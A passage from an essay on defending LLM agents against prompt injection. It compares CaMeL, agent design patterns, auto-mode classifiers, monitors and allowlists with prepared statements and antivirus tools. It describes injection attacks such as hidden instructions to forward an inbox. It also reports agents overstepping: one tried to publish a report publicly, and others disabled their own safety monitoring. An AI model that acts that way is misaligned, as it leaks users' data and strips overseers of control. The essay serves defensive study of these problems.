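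WASP still has to divide a command the same way the database does. Halfond and colleagues say it would ideally use a parser for the database's exact version of SQL, because otherwise an attacker might exploit the differences. Web application firewalls had this problem when databases added support for JSON.

### A slow cure

The MySQL database introduced prepared statements in 2004. Nineteen years later, the criminal group Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from organisations that used it. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). CISA and the FBI issued their March 2024 alert in direct response to these attacks, as Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL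 Injection Defects* explains. Security specialists were already calling flaws of this kind "unforgivable" by 2007.

In 2023 CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, also listed SQL injection among the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and among the most stubborn. This is consistent with the decline in attacks on websites that David C of the NCSC describes. Better defaults protect most new websites, but a developer can still join text into a command by hand, and a single mistake in a widely used product can expose thousands of organisations.

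CISA and the FBI therefore recommend that software companies make prepared statements the default in the libraries their developers use, and check new code for commands built in other ways. Adoption was slow because it depended on a very large number of developers each using prepared statements every time.

### Only the next token

OWASP now ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications that use language models. David C argues that nobody can build the equivalent of a prepared statement for today's models. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A label marking some of that text as data is itself more text, and the model may or may not act on it.

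David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and limit what the attacker can then do. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

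The argument is a convincing explanation of why models offer no guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often they will fail. A secretary reads the boss's instructions and the day's letters with the same eyes, yet rarely pays a stranger just because a letter says to. A model could in principle become equally reliable without a built-in boundary between instructions and data.

The argument also doesn't rule out a boundary outside the model. David C recommends one, using ordinary software to limit the system's actions. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from someone should have no more powers than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control.

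### Teaching the model the difference

Developers have tried several ways to help a model distinguish instructions from data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so the model can more easily recognise where it came from. A simpler method repeats the user's request after the outside text. Neither requires changing the model.

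Other methods use training. With structured queries, the application puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt, and the developer trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data part. A database enforces this separation every time, but a trained model may still follow instructions in the data. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text, usually with the developer above the user and the user above outside documents. The developer trains the model to follow the higher source when two conflict.

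Training can have side effects. *PromptArmor* (2025) left SecAlign, a training-based defence, out of its comparison because it made the model worse at following instructions even without an attack. PromptArmor is a competing defence, so this judgement isn't neutral. Results from newer models also suggest that the problem is avoidable. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of harmless tasks, and none of 949 injections succeeded against it. Against the older GPT-4.1, 36.1% of the same attacks succeeded.

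But these attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that the zero doesn't prove general resistance. Some of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded even against the newer GPT-6 Astra.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If the protection against SQL injection failed that often, attackers would break into systems all the time. The argument is strong for an agent that can transfer money, but weaker for one that only sorts newsletters into folders, where an occasional mistake does little harm.

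### Choosing the actions first

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that do this to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
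|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
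| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Change what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply through outside text, since this design deals with attacks in the request |

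The action selector is the closest to a prepared statement. One of its actions might be a database command with placeholders that the model fills in. It is very safe but very limited, because the agent can't use what it learns in one step to choose the next.

The other designs let the agent do more, but they offer less protection. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, it will send one email to the boss whatever the calendar contains. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

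Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think these restrictions would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on an email's contents. That seems right for requests such as "tell my team I'm on holiday next week". It is less true of "deal with the emails that came in overnight", because the assistant can't choose suitable actions before reading them.

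### An email assistant with CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. It combines the dual-model and code-then-execute designs with tags that record where each piece of data came from. Willison, who had proposed the dual-model design in 2023, explains it with the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. CaMeL handles this in five steps:

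1. A language model, here called the planner, receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software, here called the controller, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A second model, the reader, finds Bob's address in the email. The reader has no tools, and the controller accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
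4. The controller gives the address the same tag as the email it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the controller checks the policy for sending email. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never reads the email, and its program has no step for forwarding the inbox. The reader may try to follow the instruction, but it can't call tools. The worst it can do is return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. That address carries the untrusted tag, so the policy check stops the message or refers it to the user.

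The planner's program is like a prepared statement, and Bob's address is the value that fills its placeholder. The policy check is an addition, since a database doesn't check whether the values it receives should be trusted. Willison's original design had no such check and would have sent the reminder to the stranger. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw, and Willison welcomed the correction.

The tags work much like the marks in positive tainting. When the program combines two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the result gets the tags of both:

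tags(*a* combined with *b*) = tags(*a*) ∪ tags(*b*)

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tag records both the source of the data and who may read it. A policy can therefore also stop the assistant from sending a confidential file to someone not allowed to see it.

### Security and completed tasks

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 97 harmless tasks in email and files, Slack, banking and travel. Some of the material the agent has to read contains hidden instructions from attackers. The table shows how CaMeL performed in several evaluations.

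| Tasks | Policy checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, early figure | On | Not given | 67% |
| All of AgentDojo, 2026 rerun | Not stated | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Banking only, 2026 reruns | On | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |
| Banking only, 2026 reruns | Off | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71%, depending on the model |

The early figure is from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), and the rerun of the full test is from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. Its developers had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own system, which may explain part of the gap between 67% and 30%. CaMeL's performance also depends on how it is set up. Its planner has to write a program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format.

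The banking figures, from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), show that most of CaMeL's security comes from planning in advance. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the program for that task. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number is in an untrusted file, so a strict policy blocks the payment.

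Two of the five successful attacks happened in a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever instruction it found in the file. The program's structure was fixed, but the attacker could use it to do almost anything, like a prepared statement that takes an entire command as its value and runs it.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policy checks on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. It cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These two also needed it least. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the rate for Fable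 5 fell from 1.5% to zero, and the rate for GPT-5.5 was already zero without it.

On these figures alone, a company that used CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would give up useful work to stop attacks that were already failing. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks that aren't in the test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall against attacks that could adapt, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

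*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters and prompts, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that an assistant using it could need more than ten seconds to process ten emails, which would annoy a waiting customer.

### Proofs and permitted exceptions

CaMeL's developers did not prove that its tags catch every way data can influence an action, and Garby, Gordon and Sands found gaps. One arises because a program can reveal a secret by not doing something. When a friend has promised to ring if lunch is cancelled, silence means that lunch is on. CaMeL tags data that a step changes, but not data that a skipped step leaves unchanged, so an observer may be able to work out the secret from the untagged data.

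Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its tags work. The proof uses a property called noninterference. For agents that depend on chance, as language models do, it can be written roughly as:

P(*a* | *t*, *u*) = P(*a* | *t*, *u′*)

Here *t* is the trusted input, *u* and *u′* are any two untrusted inputs, and *a* is a result that the system labels as trusted. The equation means that changing the untrusted input doesn't change the probability of any trusted result. It doesn't cover what someone might learn from whether the program finishes. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, which also covers agents that write and run their own code.

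An agent that always obeyed this rule could never pay a bill it read from a file. The language therefore has an "endorse" command that lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. Because the exception is written into the program, a person or another program can check it. On the banking tasks, an agent that could use "endorse" completed about as many as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

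Both failures involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced its contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and considered it outside their system's scope.

### What the design leaves open

A bill with a false account number puts false data where the agent is supposed to look. Prepared statements don't prevent this kind of problem either, since they will store a false address that a customer types into a form. But a database usually only stores the address, while an agent may send money to the false account.

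False information can also influence which actions an agent takes. A plan often has branches, such as "if the shop is open, order lunch, and otherwise try the next one". An attacker who can make the shop look closed can choose which branch the agent follows but can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, because the planner has to prepare for every pop-up and unexpected page. A fake button can then send the agent to a malicious website by a route that the plan allows.

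Policies help little when an agent acts by clicking. A rule about sending email can check the recipient, but a click has no recipient, and the same click might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing different sources of information about the screen, but this made the defense uncertain again, as ordinary filters are. Their system also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

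The boundary between instructions and data can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one CaMeL agent may treat text as untrusted but then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the entire request as an instruction from its user. Web applications have a similar flaw when they treat everything from their own database as safe. The researchers' solution is to send the instruction and the untrusted data separately and keep the tags attached. In their tests, no attacks succeeded after this change, and agents completed only about 3 percentage points fewer tasks on average than with ordinary CaMeL.

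Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL checks them one action at a time, so it may do a lot of work before reaching a step that isn't allowed. Nikolaou and colleagues extended it to check the whole plan first. For example, if a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the system identifies the missing step and prompts the planner to add it. But this kind of check only enforces the rules people thought to write.

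CaMeL also trusts the user, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker may persuade even an honest user to paste a malicious prompt into the assistant. If the assistant summarises a document that contains an attacker's instruction, the summary may repeat the instruction, and the user might then follow it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce or dual-model design for the recruiter with the doctored CV. Either can prevent one candidate's hidden text from lowering the other candidates' scores or sending their applications to a stranger. But the candidate only wanted a better score for their own CV, and the model that reads it can still give them that. Removing the hidden text before the model reads the CV would do more to prevent this.

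## What did antivirus add when signatures were no longer enough?

Antivirus makers and their customers added four kinds of protection to the signature scanner: limits on what may run, monitoring of what programs do, faster updates, and warnings that leave the decision to the user. Limits can stop attacks nobody has seen before, and they suit agents whose jobs need only a few kinds of action. Warnings are the weakest of the four, because people get used to approving them.

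### A list of permitted programs

A scanner lets a program run unless the program matches a signature. An allowlist specifies which programs may run, and the computer refuses all others. A virus that looks different in every copy can avoid any number of signatures, but changing its appearance doesn't help against an allowlist because none of the copies will be on it.

*Implementing application control* (2011), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, allows three ways to identify an approved program.

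| Rule | What the computer checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A fingerprint calculated from the whole file | Every update to the program needs a new entry |
| Publisher certificate | Who published the program and which product it is | A genuine product can still be dangerous |
| Path | The folder that contains the program | An attacker who can write to the folder can add programs |

The guide rejects file names, because an attacker can change them as easily as "freepics.exe".

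The publisher rule depends on code signing. A software maker uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a program, and the computer checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the program, the check fails. (These signatures are unrelated to the patterns that scanners search for.) Windows can apply the same check to security software. Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* warns antivirus makers that some computers may not load their script-scanning component if it is unsigned.

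Allowlisting is one of the Essential Eight, the security measures that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends to all organisations. The best-known evidence for it comes from an earlier list of four, which also included prompt software updates and limits on administrator accounts. The directorate's *Australian Government Top Four Mitigation* estimates that at least 85% of the intrusions the agency handled in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that the four measures together would have countered. This is the agency's estimate for its own recommended measures, and it doesn't separate the effect of allowlisting from that of the other three. The agency later doubled the list to eight, as iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* reports.

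An allowlist doesn't stop attackers who can do what they want with the programs on it. Windows includes tools that administrators need, and attackers often use these instead of bringing their own, which is called "living off the land". The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to also block the tools that Microsoft lists as risky, and it tells them to keep their antivirus software.

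### The macro block of 2022

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as a spreadsheet. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade the recipients to run them. Microsoft Office blocked macros by default, but Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) explains that users could enable them by clicking one button. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove this button for files from the internet.

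Office now blocks macros in files from untrusted sources and displays that reason to the user, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Because the decision depends on where the file came from, encoding or rewriting the macro doesn't change it.

Criminals largely stopped using macros. Computer Weekly reports that the email security company Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns with this type of macro in October 2021 and about 21 in June 2022. By mid-2023, macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns Proofpoint observed, according to Computer Weekly (2023). IBM also saw 93% less spam carrying documents with such macros than a year earlier.

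Microsoft planned to start introducing the block in April 2022, then withdrew it temporarily and reinstated it in July. Much of the fall therefore came before the block was fully in place, probably because criminals were already responding to the announcement.

Criminals also switched to other methods. Macro campaigns fell by two-thirds, and campaigns that used container files (which hold other files) or Windows shortcuts rose by 175%, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). These percentages have different starting points, so they don't show whether the total number of attacks fell. No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one technique after another and copying whatever seemed to work for others. The block took away a dependable method and made criminals spend time looking for new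 ones.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent's nearest equivalent of an allowlist is its tool permissions, which determine the actions it may take. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands, and they could write rules to let some commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that almost half of its active command-line users had written such rules by June 2026.

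Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. This effectively permits almost anything, because the agent can write a program that does the same job as a forbidden command. Windows allowlists have the same weakness when they include powerful administrative tools. Claude Code's newer auto mode, which checks actions automatically, ignores rules this broad.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that prevents a program from reaching the rest of the computer. If an agent in a sandbox follows an injected instruction to delete every file, it can delete only the files inside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that edits code in one folder is fairly easy to isolate, but one that answers email and updates customer records needs access to the things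 a sandbox would protect.

Network limits control which other computers the agent can contact. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode classified the action as risky and blocked it. A network rule that allowed only the internal drive would also have stopped the leak, without needing to assess the risk.

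A site's address doesn't always show whether it is safe to send code there, because one code-sharing site can hold both a company's private code and projects that anyone can read. Auto mode therefore checks whether the particular destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code.

These limits work alongside filters. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial feature, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the automatic check might allow some risky actions, and it still recommended isolated environments.

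### Watching programs as they run

If attackers use permitted programs, defenders have to watch what those programs do. Endpoint detection software does this on each laptop or server and can block activity that looks malicious. NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* recommends it to organisations that want something easier than full allowlisting, though it may protect them slightly less.

Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets antivirus software inspect a script just before it runs, also watches macros while they are running. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes the process:

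1. The user opens a document and enables its macros.
2. As the macro runs, Office keeps a log of its requests to Windows and other software.
3. If the macro makes a request that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses it and sends the log to the antivirus software.
4. The antivirus software judges the behaviour. If it is harmless, the macro continues. If it is malicious, Office closes the session.

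This avoids a problem with inspecting scripts earlier. Attackers disguised their scripts so heavily that most signatures described the disguise instead of the attack. When harmless scripts used similar code, a signature for the disguise would have raised too many false alarms.

The best published measurement concerns PowerShell, a Windows tool that administrators use to automate work and attackers use to control computers. For *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019) trained detectors on code collected through AMSI at a large antivirus company. When tested on data from a later period than its training data, the best detector caught nearly 90% of malicious code with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The company has used it since April 2019.

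That false alarm rate is low, but computers run a lot of scripts. The company recorded about 374 million AMSI scans within its own organisation in one week. If 0.1% of them had caused false alarms, staff would have faced about 374,000 alarms. The real number may be much smaller, since many scans probably involve the same few scripts, which staff would need to check only once.

Attackers also try to turn AMSI off. Hendler and colleagues found such attempts in their data and note that antivirus software can treat them as malicious. Ordinary programs have little reason to disable a security scan, so trying to is a much clearer warning than an unusual encoding.

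### Watching an agent's tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to do something, such as send an email or run a command. In auto mode, before these calls run, a trained classifier checks them for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks a call, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue.

OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. The agent doesn't have to wait for the review, but it may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action. For some types of connection the monitor can only send an alert, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces.

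If an agent is slowly copying files, a late alarm may still protect the rest, but it is no use after a single irreversible payment. AMSI's design for macros suggests a compromise, which is to let routine calls run and pause only the high-risk ones for inspection.

A monitor may also need to look at many calls together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways the company's tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

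The evidence for auto mode comes mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. It compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

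The company also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or any other extra safeguard, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so we can learn little from this test about how much it adds. The attacks were also designed for an older model, and nobody adapted them to the new ones.

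### New signatures within hours

An antivirus company can use a virus sample from one customer to protect the others by writing a signature and distributing it to everyone. This is quick only if scanners can use the new signature without changes to their code. Ször and Ferrie warn that some metamorphic viruses needed a new detection method, and that customers might wait weeks or months for a new product version if the company couldn't deliver the method as a database update.

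The time saved can protect many computers. If an attack reaches 1,000 new computers a day, a signature that arrives after six weeks is too late for 42,000 computers, compared with 250 for one that arrives after six hours.

Makers of guardrails have the same problem, because retraining a model takes time. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco uses signatures to fill the gap:

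1. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and reports about attacks on language models.
2. The system gives each report a priority score, and analysts review those that score highest.
3. If an attack has a recognisable pattern, an analyst writes a signature for it in YARA, a pattern-matching tool originally made for malware.
4. The team runs the signature on a large collection of stored prompts to look for false alarms, then releases it to customers gradually.
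5. Another program generates examples of the attack, which developers use to train the next version of the guardrail.

The priority score, from 0 to 5, is:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* how easy the attack is to carry out. Suppose the technique scores 5 and the models and ease both score 4. The total is then 3.7 if the source's credibility is 2, and 4.7 if it is 5. A new research paper tends to get a lower credibility score because other scientists may not have reviewed it and the attack may be only theoretical.

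A signature will miss many paraphrases, but it can catch people who copy a published prompt. Its effects are also easy to predict because it changes the result only for inputs that match it. Retraining a guardrail, by contrast, can change its decision on any input, so the Cisco team first runs each new model alongside the old one, without letting it block anything, and compares the results. Moving customers to the new model takes days or weeks.

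The paper doesn't report how many attacks this system stopped. Anthropic's work with the AI safety company Apollo Research provides some evidence that quick repairs can also help against attacks other than those that prompted them. Apollo shared attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic improved its classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

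### The cost of updating everyone at once

A fast update system can also distribute a mistake quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its endpoint detection software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers couldn't start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

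Swanda and colleagues cite this accident and others from 2010 and 2012 as reasons for caution. Their system keeps the old version of the guardrail when a new one is released, so it can switch customers back immediately if something goes wrong. A gradual release also limits how many customers a mistake can affect. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of those computers, it would have crashed about 85,000 and probably noticed the problem before updating the rest.

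A gradual release also leaves the customers who get the update last exposed for longer. A company can reasonably release a narrow signature faster than a new model, and can move faster still when attackers are already using the attack. Cloudflare had an outage during the React2Shell emergency when a hurried change bypassed its gradual release system.

### Asking the user

When software can't decide whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. Windows Vista did this with User Account Control, which showed a warning when a program tried to change important parts of the system. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) reports that users complained about the frequent pop-ups from the start and that Apple mocked the pop-ups in a television advertisement. Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, conceded that User Account Control was one of Vista's most controversial features.

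Complaints don't prove that people ignored the warnings, but the history of macros is better evidence. Office warned people about macros for years, but enough of them still clicked the button to enable macros that criminals stayed interested until Microsoft removed the button.

Users of coding agents see far more requests than Vista users did, sometimes hundreds in a day. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone isn't alarming. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran auto mode on the same commands.

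| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 commands. At their usual success rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only six, so the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

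These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because no mistake in the test environment could damage their own projects. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a particular command. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people read the plans. A developer who wants useful human supervision should therefore ask rarely, and only about decisions the user can understand. Auto mode partly does this by returning to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.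 Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

### Why scanners stayed dominant

None of these additions replaced the scanner. Ször and Ferrie write that integrity checkers and behaviour blockers, which are more general, never became as popular as scanners. An integrity checker records what each program looks like and raises an alarm if the program changes, and a behaviour blocker stops programs that act like viruses. Both can detect viruses that nobody has seen before, but some old DOS viruses defeated them, and people wrongly concluded that the methods were useless. Making them work well on Windows also required a lot more technology.

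Scanners probably also had the advantage of requiring less work from their users. A legitimate update changes a program just as an infection does, so the user of an integrity checker has to work out which has happened. An installer may do many of the same things as a virus. A scanner can name the virus it has found and often remove it. Most people could install a scanner and forget about it until it found something.

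The newer methods also improved scanners. In Microsoft's demonstration of AMSI, a standard signature detected a heavily disguised script. A guardrail can improve in the same way if developers let it inspect an agent's tool calls as well as the text the agent reads.

### Listing actions instead of inputs

A company can list the programs its staff need but not every email its agent might usefully read, so an allowlist of inputs would make most agents useless. The actions an agent needs are often much easier to list.

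Take an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. Customers can write anything, but the agent may need only to look up an order, send a reply to the customer who asked and refund up to £50. If *P* is the set of permitted actions, the worst that the agent can do in a single step is:

max harm(*a*), for all *a* in *P*

This expression doesn't include the text that the agent reads, so the refund can't exceed £50, whatever an attacker writes. As with a prepared statement, the developer doesn't need to predict the attack.

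The expression covers only one step, but harm can build up over several. A thousand refunds of £50 cost £50,000, so the company also needs a daily limit. Two permissions can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files, even if it needs both for its work. Systems such as CaMeL deal with this by tracking where data came from and who may receive it.

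The method works less well for general-purpose agents. A coding agent may need thousands of commands, and its user can't predict which ones. A developer can still limit which files and networks those commands reach, but has to rely more on monitoring within those limits.

Software that the agent can't change has to enforce the limits. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An instruction not to touch the monitoring works only if the agent follows it. Windows' application control is a better model because it can use virtualisation to protect itself even from an attacker with administrator rights. A company can likewise keep an agent's permissions and activity logs on a separate system for which the agent has no password.
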